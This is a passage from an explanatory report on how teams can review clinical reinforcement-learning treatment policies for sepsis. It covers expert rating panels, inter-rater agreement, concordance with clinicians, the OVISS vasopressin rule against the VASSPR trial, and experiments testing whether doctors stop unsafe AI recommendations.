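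Against this reference, the policy's average error was 0.9 units an hour in the internal data, compared with 1.97 for the treating clinicians. Neither the policy nor those clinicians could see ahead, so hindsight did not clearly favour either. Six other clinicians then chose their own doses, also with access to the full record. Senior intensivists had an average error of 0.82 units, junior ones 1.15 and nurse practitioners 1.23. Hindsight probably helped these six, as the researchers point out. None of these three differences from the policy was statistically significant, but there were too few patients to conclude that the policy and the clinicians are equally good.

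### What the scales measure

The sepsis panel rated treatments from 1, most likely to harm the patient, to 7, most likely to help. Between one and four treatments per case had the highest rating, so a test that allowed only one correct answer would have marked some equally good choices as wrong. In at least one case the highest rating was 5, meaning that even the best option was only somewhat likely to help. Choosing a treatment rated 6 when the best is rated 7 is not a fault, so for a safety review it makes more sense to count how often the policy's choice falls in the harmful part of the scale than how often it has the highest rating.

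A rating also needs a baseline. Of the 88 treatments, 29.5% scored 5 or higher, so a program that picked from the lists at random would recommend something helpful roughly three times in ten. The team should score a random policy and the most common treatment in the same way, as Gottesman and colleagues did in their mortality plots.

Wang and colleagues used separate 1-to-5 scales for effectiveness (control of high glucose) and safety (risk of low glucose). This is better than one overall score because a large insulin dose can rate well on effectiveness and badly on safety. Averages can still hide the cases that matter. For 81.4% of 226 insulin doses, the policy's dose was within 20% of the panel's and changed treatment in the same direction. A team would learn more from reviewing the other 42 doses than from the average error of 1.18 units. The experts who set the reference doses also rated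 the plans, so a plan close to their own preferences could do well on both dose agreement and ratings.

In another test, the same panel compared the policy's plan with the treating physician's and chose the policy's 64.2% of the time. When the experts repeated the review at least two weeks later, they chose it 65.8% of the time. These percentages fit 77 and 79 votes out of 120, the total if three experts each judged 40 cases. The similar totals do not show that each expert made the same choice about the same patient both times. If every vote had been an independent random draw with these probabilities, the two reviews would have matched on about 54% of votes. The team should report how many individual votes changed. It should also examine the cases where the experts did not choose the policy's plan, because a policy that is preferred in most cases can still be dangerous in the others.

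### Ratings of a single step and fatigue

Most panels judge one decision at a time, although a policy advises on a patient repeatedly. If 98% of recommendations are acceptable and faults occur independently, the chance of at least one fault over 14 steps is

$$1-0.98^{14}\approx 0.25$$

so a quarter of patients would receive bad advice at some point. Doses can also be acceptable singly and harmful together, as with repeated fluid or the sudden changes in vasopressor dose that Jia and colleagues found.

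Desman and colleagues had their two blinded intensivists rate a whole day of hourly insulin doses, which can reveal some of these patterns. However, as in the hazard counts, the policy chose each dose for a condition that resulted from the doses staff had given. The regimen is therefore a list of 24 separate recommendations, not a course of treatment that any patient would have received. Raters can judge a simulated course as a whole, but then any fault in the simulator affects their verdict.

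Rating long courses is also tiring. Each of the two intensivists had to rate nine regimens for each of 20 patients on three questions, a total of 540 answers. In the later experiment with the six sepsis vignettes, physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case to make one decision. At that pace, 60 cases would take an hour and three-quarters, not counting the time to rate alternatives. Tired raters may start to accept whatever looks familiar.

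The team can limit the effects of fatigue by splitting the work into short sessions and giving each rater the cases in a different order, so that fatigue does not always affect the ratings of the same patients. Showing a few cases twice, without telling the raters, shows how consistent each rater is. The repeats should come before raters use the system. In Wang and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed plans at the bedside, worked with the policy for more than two weeks, and then did a second review. Their adoption rate rose to 77.5% at the second review, which the paper reports as a 31.25% increase. The physicians may have learned that the advice was good, or they may only have become less critical as they grew used to it.

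### Measuring agreement between raters

If two experts disagree about which recommendations are faulty, the number of faults found depends on which expert the team asked. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which the experts give the same judgment, but this is misleading when most recommendations are acceptable.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
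| Rater A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But two people who accepted 88% and 87% of cases at random would also agree most of the time, with probability

$$p_e=0.88\times 0.87+0.12\times 0.13=0.7812$$

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement, it is

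$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.7812}{1-0.7812}\approx 0.31$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Even with 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 0 to 0.6. The disagreement is easier to see in the table, where both raters rejected only five of the 20 recommendations that at least one of them rejected.

Kappa depends on how common faults are. If the same two raters agreed on 85 of 100 cases, but about half of the recommendations were faulty, kappa would be 0.70. A targeted sample contains more faults, so it can produce a higher kappa than a random sample even if the raters are no better at recognising faults. A team should therefore publish the whole table and not compare kappas from different kinds of sample.

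The number of options also affects how often two raters agree by chance. The physiotherapist and the policy chose among four actions. In the real sessions, the policy made the game harder about 42% of the time, made it easier 29%, and kept or switched it in the rest. If the physiotherapist used the four actions in the same proportions, the two would match by chance about 30% of the time. If the reported 87.5% counts matching choices, kappa is about 0.82, far higher than in the example above, although the raw percentages are nearly the same. This estimate is rough because it applies the proportions from the 36 real sessions to all 72. The policy's own instability is a useful comparison for the 12.5% disagreement. When the researchers retrained the policy with a different random seed, it changed its recommendation in 18% of states.

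Weighted kappa suits a seven-point scale, and other agreement statistics can handle more than two raters. High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, because experts can share a mistaken belief.

### Settling differences

Panel members should discuss a case only after they have all submitted their ratings. In the sepsis panel, if the five ratings for a treatment differed by more than three points, the experts discussed it and agreed on a score. Otherwise, the researchers took the median. The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments, even though all five had long experience and had read the same description.

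The three-point rule can still hide an important disagreement. If the ratings were 3, 3, 5, 6 and 6, the panel wouldn't discuss them, and the consensus rating would be 5, or somewhat likely to help, even though two experts had placed the treatment on the harmful side of the scale. For a safety review, it would be better to discuss any treatment with ratings on both sides of the midpoint.

A stricter rule is to discuss every recommendation that even one rater considers dangerous. If three raters each independently recognise 70% of faults, at least one will object to 97% of the faulty recommendations, while a majority will object to only 78%. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each rater also objects to 5% of sound recommendations, the panel will have to discuss about 14% of them, or eight or nine in a set of 60. That is manageable, but the rule will catch fewer additional faults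 if the raters tend to miss the same ones.

In the discussion, a rater who objects to a treatment should speak first, before senior colleagues defend it. The team should keep the original ratings and the reason for any change, since a forced consensus can make a real clinical controversy look settled. If the experts still disagree, the team should record the disagreement instead of averaging the ratings. The panel's judgment may also differ from ordinary practice. In the later experiment, physicians without advice chose one of the panel's top-rated treatments only 47% of the time.

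### Language models as substitute raters

A language model could rate thousands of recommendations at little cost and without fatigue. Evidence from related tasks, such as Tan and colleagues' scoring of hospital courses and Mandyam's predicted measurements, is encouraging but doesn't settle whether a model could replace clinicians on a panel. A model that can summarise a hospital course or predict a measurement may still miss a dangerous dose.

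High agreement with clinicians would not show that it can. In the example with 100 recommendations, a model that accepted everything would agree with rater A 88% of the time and with rater B 87%. This is higher than the two clinicians' agreement with each other, but the model would miss every fault and have a kappa of zero. A team should test a model on recommendations that clinicians have rejected, along with some sound ones, and report how many of each it gets right.

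Running the same model ten times does not produce a panel of ten, because the runs will tend to repeat the same mistakes. A model that helped write the policy's reward is no more independent than the physiotherapist who helped set the priorities in the rehabilitation study. A language model could still help choose cases by screening a large number of recommendations and sending the suspicious ones to the panel as a targeted sample. Clinicians would also have to review a random sample of the recommendations it passed to find out what it had missed.

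## Deciding whether a disputed recommendation is a fault

After the panel finishes its ratings, the team has a list of recommendations that at least one clinician objected to. Some will be errors. But a policy can improve on current practice only by recommending something clinicians would not have done, so a good policy would produce such a list too. For each item, the team has to decide whether the policy is wrong, the clinician is wrong, or it is too early to tell.

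### Concordance as a safety floor and as a ceiling

Developers often report concordance with clinicians as a measure of quality. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which trained a policy on MIMIC-III, counts how often the policy and the clinician choose the same dose combination. It also reports the probability that the policy assigns to the clinician's dose, and treats a low probability as a sign that the dose was poor by the policy's standards. The same disagreement can therefore count against the policy on the first measure and against the clinician on the second.

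There are good reasons to want high concordance. Treating clinicians see things that never enter the record, and the record contains outcomes only for treatments patients received. The data therefore provide the least evidence about a policy's recommendations where they depart furthest from practice. A policy that stays close to practice is also unlikely to do much worse than the care patients already receive.

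The argument against is that all the benefit has to come from the disagreements. If each patient has one decision, *c* is the share of patients for whom the policy and the clinician agree, and *g* is the average benefit among the others, then

$$\text{overall benefit}=(1-c)\,g$$

With 95% concordance and a benefit of 2 percentage points in mortality where the two differ, overall mortality falls by 0.1 points.

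Neither argument supports a target for the concordance rate. In Lu and colleagues' hourly data, clinicians gave no vasopressor in 84% of steps. A policy that never gave one would match 84% of their vasopressor decisions and leave every patient in shock without the drug. A policy with high concordance can also outperform clinicians. If clinicians chose the best treatment 90% of the time, a policy that always chose it would match them 90% of the time.

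Clinicians do not always agree with one another either. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* found that participants who saw no advice made the same choice as the majority of senior physicians in 63% of 24 decisions, even though some participants belonged to that majority. They matched the AI Clinician's hidden recommendation in 33%. A team that reports a policy's concordance with clinicians should also report how often clinicians agree with one another, then examine the disagreements. A policy with 95% concordance over 10,000 decisions has 500 disagreements, and if a tenth of these are dangerous, 50 decisions could harm someone. Another policy might disagree 3,000 times and still be safer, if each disagreement is a harmless difference of 100 mL.

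### Objections that experts can settle

An objection is strongest when the chart or basic physiology can settle it. An intensivist doesn't need a trial to know that a patient on high doses of two drugs cannot go home in four hours, or that a patient who has chosen comfort care should not receive aggressive treatment to prolong life. One case shows that a fault is possible, but the team needs a count over the whole dataset to find out how common it is.

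| Fault | Clinical sign | Why a value estimate can miss it | Test on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible course | A simulated patient recovers within hours | Importance sampling doesn't use simulated courses, and a model-based estimate contains the same error | Compare simulated and recorded lengths of stay and responses to treatment |
| No indication | Vasopressor at normal blood pressure | Most such patients survive whatever they receive | Count recommendations by blood pressure, for policy and clinicians |
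| Wrong order | Vasopressor before any fluid | The state may omit earlier treatment | Split recommendations by fluid already given |
| Impractical action | A dose too small to order, or a change too sudden to make safely | The estimate scores dose categories, not actual orders | List the real doses in each category and count large changes between steps |
| Missing diagnosis or finding | Large fluid dose in heart failure | The estimate averages patients with and without the condition | Find the condition in notes and compare the two groups |
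| Wrong goal | Aggressive treatment for a patient receiving comfort care | The reward counts every death as a failure | Find treatment limits in notes and repeat the estimate without those patients |
| Unsupported dose | A rare dose with no apparent reason | A few lucky survivors can give it the highest value | Count the patients behind each recommended dose and retrain with a higher minimum |

The team should also check the facts behind an objection, because clinicians overlook things in a chart. One participant in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then looked at the data again and noticed that the patient had received no fluid. When the team counts how often a policy's recommendations are unsafe, it should report the same rate for the treating clinicians, whose decisions met some of Festor and colleagues' definitions of unsafe treatment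 more than half the time.

### Effects too small for experience to reveal

Experts have much less authority over small average effects. Suppose that one of two acceptable treatments lowers mortality in septic shock from 33% to 31%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a randomised trial would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.33\times0.67+0.31\times0.69)}{0.02^2}\approx 8{,}500$$

patients in each group. An intensivist who treated 200 such patients a year would need 85 years to see 17,000 of them, and would not have chosen their treatments at random. If this intensivist is sure which treatment is better, the certainty must come from somewhere other than experience.

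Hospital records may not reveal such effects either. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 neural networks on the records of 33,779 intensive-care patients to predict how severity of illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Networks that received the fluid and vasopressor doses clinicians gave during that period had almost the same accuracy as networks that did not. Accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers replaced the real doses with zeros or shuffled them at random.

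Park and colleagues predicted the doses poorly from the patients' condition, especially for fluids, which counts against the explanation that the doses add no information because clinicians always treat similar patients alike. They conclude that the doses vary, but not enough to cause measurable differences in outcome. They also accept that their networks may not have used the doses effectively. The networks predicted severity scores, not deaths, so a difference of two percentage points in mortality could exist without affecting these results.

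### Local habit and hindsight

Clinicians have little evidence about small effects, so they tend to compare a recommendation with what they're used to. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, eight of the 24 participants expected the policy to follow the guidelines. Five, mostly the more experienced, judged both the policy and other clinicians against their own practice. Some saw the policy's agreement with common practice as a weakness, because they thought most clinicians gave too much fluid.

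Hospitals differ in how they use vasopressin, a hormone that doctors add when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, report that a Boston hospital gave it to nearly half of its patients and started it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.28 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A group of Pennsylvania hospitals gave it to a quarter, starting at 0.6. A policy that recommended starting at 0.4 would look late to a panel from Boston and early to one from Pennsylvania.

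According to Medscape's *Vasopressin May Promote Lower Mortality in Septic Shock*, the panel behind the 2021 international sepsis guideline had too little evidence to recommend a threshold for starting vasopressin. It wrote instead that "in our practice" doctors usually start the drug at norepinephrine doses of 0.25 to 0.5. A rater who rejects a recommendation for departing from this guidance is therefore relying on other experts' usual practice. The response form should ask raters whether their objection rests on a trial, on physiology or on usual practice.

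Knowing the outcome also distorts judgment. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who considered the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

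If the patient died, this bias makes the clinician's dose look worse and the policy's alternative look better, and it does the reverse if the patient did well. A team that selects patients because they died unexpectedly may therefore be too lenient with the policy. If reviewers must see the outcome, the team can measure the bias as Caplan and colleagues did, by giving half the reviewers a version of the case with a different outcome.

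### Vasopressors before fluids

Several clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* thought that the AI Clinician's advice to start a vasopressor made no sense. One objected that the patient's blood pressure was not low. Another said that the patient should have fluid first and that "we never jump straight to vasopressors."

The team can settle the objection about blood pressure by checking the chart. A vasopressor has little purpose in a patient whose pressure is adequate without one, so a policy that often recommends one for such patients has a fault. The team should exclude patients whose pressure is normal only because they are already on the drug.

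The objection about order is harder to uphold, because randomised trials have compared the two approaches. The CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, enrolled 1,563 American patients whose blood pressure was still low after one to three litres of fluid. Half received vasopressors early and little more fluid, and the rest received more fluid and vasopressors later. By day 90, 14.0% of the early-vasopressor group and 14.9% of the other group had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily explain.

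A later trial, ARISE FLUIDS, randomised 1,000 emergency patients to a similar choice for 6 to 24 hours. Its investigators started from the view that nobody knew which approach was better, according to the abstract reproduced in *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, on the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's. The clinicians who commented on the results for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal were still unsure. Fluid in the lungs was more common in the group given more fluid (5.0% against 0.6%), but deaths were somewhat, though not significantly, more common in the vasopressor group. One commentator concluded that early, unrestricted fluid might offer a better chance of survival until a larger trial proves otherwise.

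A panel therefore has no grounds to call early vasopressors an error in a patient who has already had a litre or two of fluid and still has low blood pressure. One participant in the AI Clinician study called this kind of choice a coin toss. But CLOVERS did not test vasopressors in patients who had received no fluid, so a panel can still call that recommendation an error. To tell the two cases apart, the developers should sort all the policy's vasopressor recommendations by blood pressure and by fluid already given. If many are for patients with low pressure who have had no fluid, the likely cause is that the policy's state omits past treatment.

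### The OVISS rule for starting vasopressin

OVISS, a study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, concerns only when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. The researchers learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. At each one-hour step, for up to 120 hours, the options were to start vasopressin or wait.

According to *OVISS*, an appraisal on the critical-care review site The Bottom Line, the reward subtracted 20 points for death and added one point for every hour survived. It also added three points for a falling organ failure score and one point each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose.

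The researchers tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the second group, the rule recommended starting vasopressin far more often than clinicians started it, and in less severely ill patients.

| External patients | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Started vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours after onset of shock (median) | 5 | 4 |
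| Norepinephrine dose at start, micrograms/kg/min (median) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score at start, 0 to 24 (median) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate at start, mmol/L (median) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the gain was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The researchers also compared hours when clinicians' decisions matched the rule's recommendation with hours when they didn't. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were lower when the decisions matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91), and the association was similar in all three external datasets. The odds of needing dialysis were about half as high (odds ratio 0.47), but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

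About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. If the odds ratio measured a real effect of following the rule, mortality would fall to about 36%.

### How well the OVISS result withstands criticism

Finding the same association in several hospital systems makes chance an unlikely explanation. It does less to rule out confounding, because doctors in different hospitals respond to the same bedside signs. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, note that the data did not include which antibiotics were chosen or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

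The researchers report an E-value of 1.46. Because death was common, the odds ratio overstates the relative risk, and the usual correction takes its square root. The calculation is then

$$RR=\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.81}}\approx1.11,\qquad E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}\approx1.46$$

A missing factor that made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely, and improved survival to the same degree, could therefore explain the whole association. The same formula applied to the upper confidence limit of 0.91 gives 1.27, so a still weaker factor would make the result non-significant. A factor that raised both agreement and mortality, as the paper describes it, would hide a benefit rather than create an apparent one. A more likely candidate is an attentive team that starts vasopressin early and also gives antibiotics promptly. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may reflect greater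 vigilance.

They also ran two checks that should have shown no effect if the method was sound. The first tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no association. This check cannot detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour. The second tested a rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with that rule did not predict lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). Because this rule also starts vasopressin early, the result gives some reason to doubt that starting early helps patients in general.

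The choice of comparison rules made the OVISS rule look better. The simple rules in the study started treatment only when lactate was above 4, the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7, or pressure was low at least 12 hours after onset. Murray and colleagues consider these too late to be clinically relevant and suggest comparing the OVISS rule with starting at a lactate above 2, a dose above 0.25, or six hours from onset. Without such a comparison, the team cannot tell whether a complicated rule is better than starting sooner.

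The result also depended on the set-up. It lost statistical significance with two-hour steps or when every part of the reward had equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio for death was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). Murray and colleagues ask for tests with much lower discount factors because, they argue, even 0.90 emphasises the long term. This is unconvincing with hourly steps, since a factor of 0.90 already reduces the weight of a death 24 hours away to 8%. Their concern about the reward is better founded. Small hourly points can add up to more than the penalty for death. In an example from The Bottom Line, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours and one who dies there after 44 hours both score 24, leaving aside discounting and the other points.

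The published counts give a reviewing team reason to read the charts of patients who received vasopressin although the rule never recommended it. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 external patients, clinicians gave it to 3,186, and 2,362 patients were in both groups. By subtraction, clinicians gave vasopressin to 824 of the 1,333 patients for whom the rule never recommended it, or 62%, compared with 27% of the patients for whom it did. Some of the 824 may have received the drug before the rule could recommend it. Otherwise, the rule did not recommend vasopressin for patients whom clinicians thought needed it most.

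There is even less evidence on the exact timing. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 received it in the recommended hour. Another 509 neither received it nor had it recommended. If the counts are comparable, treatment matched the rule throughout for only about 850 of the 10,217 patients, most of whom never received the drug.

It is also easy to find other rules for which mortality was lower among patients whose care agreed with the rule. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not, and the difference remained after adjustment. Under this protocol, a patient on 0.15 would not yet get vasopressin,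 whereas under the OVISS rule they often would. However, the study is weak evidence against starting early, because in about two-thirds of the departures from the protocol, the patient reached the threshold and did not get the drug.

Earlier trials also suggest a smaller effect. Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of vasopressin and similar drugs that found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Yet those trials did not necessarily test an early start. In VASST, the largest, with 778 patients, the study drug was started an average of 11.9 hours after patients qualified, according to NEJM Clinician. Observational studies reported in 2025 favoured starting sooner. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes one in which the odds of death were 31% lower when treatment started in the first six hours. But SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*,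 a commentary on another database study, concluded that outcomes depend on the severity of shock and not on time limits. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensivist Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### The VASSPR trial

A randomised trial with results published in October 2026 tested much the same question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) ... Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between recommending vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 and recommending it when the dose reached 0.4. The electronic order included that month's threshold, and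 doctors could depart from it for individual patients.

HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that, among 3,959 patients, 28-day mortality was 31.8% with the lower threshold and 33.0% with the higher one. The median dose before vasopressin was 0.14 under the lower threshold and 0.34 under the higher, not far from the 0.20 for the OVISS rule and 0.37 for clinicians. Among patients whose treatment the strategies were likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one.

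A rough 95% interval for the difference in mortality, ignoring the grouping by hospital, runs from about 4 points in favour of the lower threshold to nearly 2 points against it. A hospital that adopted the lower threshold would therefore be unlikely to see the five-point fall suggested by OVISS. But the trial doesn't exclude a fall of that size among the patients who actually start early. The investigators expected about 70% of patients to reach a norepinephrine dose of 0.1. If 68% of these started early and gained five points each, mortality in the whole hospital group would fall by

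$$0.70\times0.68\times5\approx2.4\text{ points}$$

which is within the interval.

Supporters of the OVISS rule could reply that it is valuable because it chooses the right moment for each patient, which a fixed threshold cannot do. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, note that the effects in observational data seem to depend on severity, so a neutral average could hide benefit for some patients and harm for others. But the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients. If nearly everyone should have it, and usually early, a low fixed threshold ought to capture much of the benefit.

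The trial is also less informative about kidneys than it first appears. Both groups had a median of 29 days free of dialysis or similar treatment. Most patients with septic shock never need dialysis, so the median would probably be the same even if one strategy spared many patients from it.

Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, told Europa Press in *Sepsis* that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before giving an expensive infusion that the patient may not need. Mortality was no higher with the lower threshold, so the trial would have given little support to a panel that had rejected the OVISS rule in 2025 as dangerous. It would also have given little support to a panel that had approved the rule as life-saving.

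### Reject, repair, restrict or send to a trial

The team can take each disputed recommendation through the same steps and stop at the first that applies.

1. Check the objection against the chart, using only what staff knew at the time. If the clinician misread the facts, withdraw the objection.
2. If the policy lacked information that would change the treatment, or if the set-up misrepresented the choice, repair the policy. Retrain it and repeat the count from the table of faults.
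3. If the policy had the information and the treatment still has no indication or is impossible to carry out, reject the recommendation. Block it for every patient in the same situation.
4. If the treatment is reasonable but few similar patients received it, restrict the policy to patients for whom the records contain enough cases.
5. If there are enough cases and informed clinicians still disagree, send the question to a trial. Until there is a result, the policy should not present its choice as better than usual care.

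Repairing the policy comes before blocking its recommendations, because blocking a recommendation leaves its cause in place. For example, if the policy ignores past treatment, blocking vasopressors for patients who have had no fluid will not stop it from recommending a seventh litre of fluid for a patient who has had six.

With mortality near 33%, the team would need about 85 patients who received the treatment to estimate their mortality to within 10 percentage points, before any allowance for confounding. With six patients, as in the state of the bypass patient whom Ji and colleagues inspected, the margin would be nearly 40 points. The team also needs similar patients who received something else, because it can't evaluate the alternative if everyone got the same dose.

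Overlap weighting is one way to find patients for whom both treatments were common. If *e* is the probability that a patient with certain readings receives the treatment, each treated patient has a weight of 1 − *e* and each untreated patient a weight of *e*. A treated patient's weight is 0.5 if clinicians were evenly divided but 0.05 if 95% of similar patients received the treatment. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk of renal replacement therapy* (2026) used this method for patients with cirrhosis and found no sign that early vasopressin protected the kidneys. A policy restricted in this way would advise only on patients about whom clinicians already differ. But the weights are based on recorded data, so two patients may appear equivalent even though the doctor at the bedside saw an obvious difference.

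Under this procedure, recommending vasopressors at normal blood pressure belongs at step 3, unless the developers find that the policy received only an average for the patient's state, not the actual pressure. Recommending vasopressors before any fluid probably belongs at step 2. Large trials have compared more fluid with early vasopressors after the initial litres, and neither was clearly better, so a policy could list both and leave the choice to the clinician.

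The OVISS rule belongs at step 4 or 5. Its recommendations need more support from the records for patients in whom clinicians rarely start vasopressin as early as the rule advises. For other patients, a trial should compare the rule with both usual care and a simple low threshold for starting vasopressin. Without the low-threshold comparison, any benefit over usual care might come only from starting sooner. Hospitals can run such trials through their ordinary record systems. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, planned for 300 patients, in which decision-support software randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin.

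Some disputes involve differences in outcome too small for a trial to detect in practice. Investigators would need about 48,000 patients to detect a true difference of 1.2 points, like the one observed in VASSPR. In such cases the team may have to choose on other grounds, such as cost, side effects or the nurses' workload, and should record that it did so.

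## Testing whether clinicians catch bad recommendations

Requiring a clinician to approve every dose, which developers often offer as the answer to concerns about a policy's remaining faults, protects patients only from the faults the clinician notices. Suppose one policy gives dangerous advice in 50 of every 1,000 decisions and clinicians stop 90% of it, so five dangerous doses reach patients. A second policy gives dangerous advice in only 20 of every 1,000, but its errors look plausible and clinicians stop only half of them, so ten dangerous doses reach patients. A panel that only counted faults would prefer the second policy, even though it lets through twice as many dangerous doses.

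Clinicians can also reject good advice, in which case the policy helps no one. A review team therefore has to test the policy with the people who will supervise it, by showing them advice of known quality and recording what they order.

### How far advice moves a prescription

Researchers at Imperial College London, including developers of the AI Clinician, have run a series of such tests. The first, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe an hour's fluid and vasopressor for patients from MIMIC-III. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the screen also showed the range of doses clinicians had given patients in the same state, the dose the AI Clinician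 recommended, or that recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's dose prescribed fluid rates that differed from those in the no-advice group by an average of 90 mL an hour, and vasopressor doses that differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When the dose came with an explanation, the differences were 85 mL and 0.05 micrograms, so the explanation had no measurable extra effect. Showing other clinicians' doses produced differences of 70 mL and 0.04 micrograms, neither statistically significant. These averages ignore direction, and doctors' prescriptions vary anyway, so the averages would be above zero even if advice had no effect. They also don't show whether the prescriptions improved, since the study had no reference dose.

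The explanation listed the five readings closest to the average for the patient's state. Like the chart in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, it explained why the patient belonged to that state, not why the policy chose the dose. Several doctors said the listed readings made little physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so a team can't use a satisfaction survey in place of measuring prescriptions.

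The advice also changed how much prescriptions varied between doctors. They varied more when the suggested dose was higher than the doses doctors chose without advice, and less when it was lower. Developers who expect a policy to make care more uniform should test whether it does.

### Deliberately unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of 38 doctors assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctor prescribed a dose of each drug for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a large screen, and could then change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended dose automatically.

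The researchers wrote the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which involved extreme overdosing or underdosing. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

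Doctors stopped the unsafe advice in 83% of 76 trials, so about 13 dangerous doses would have gone ahead. They also stopped the safe advice in 29% of 152 trials. If requests for a senior opinion count as catching the error, the figure for unsafe advice rises to 92%, leaving about six dangerous doses. The paper's abstract describes this 92% as rejection, but asking for help is not rejecting the advice, and the experiment did not include the senior doctor's answer. Doctors asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice, so the advice prompted some of the requests, but doctors might have made many of them anyway.

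The 29% rate of stopping safe recommendations matters more when unsafe ones are rare. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one objection in 18 would concern an unsafe dose. Some of the others would reflect reasonable differences in practice, but doctors who find that their objections are usually unnecessary may start to object less.

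Counting stopped recommendations also misses a subtler effect. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees advice to give 0.60, rejects it as absurd, and then orders 0.18. The doctor has stopped the unsafe advice, but the patient receives 80% more of the drug than the doctor first intended. The researchers measured this with

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{first dose}}$$

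which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice, 1 if the doctor adopts it in full, and 0.16 in the example. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, vasopressor prescriptions moved by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors whose doses moved most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which is some reassurance if a senior colleague is available.

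Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care stopped unsafe advice about as often as more experienced doctors (79% against 83%). But they asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for the senior group. A hospital that relies on doctors to stop unsafe advice has to make sure they have someone to ask, including at night.

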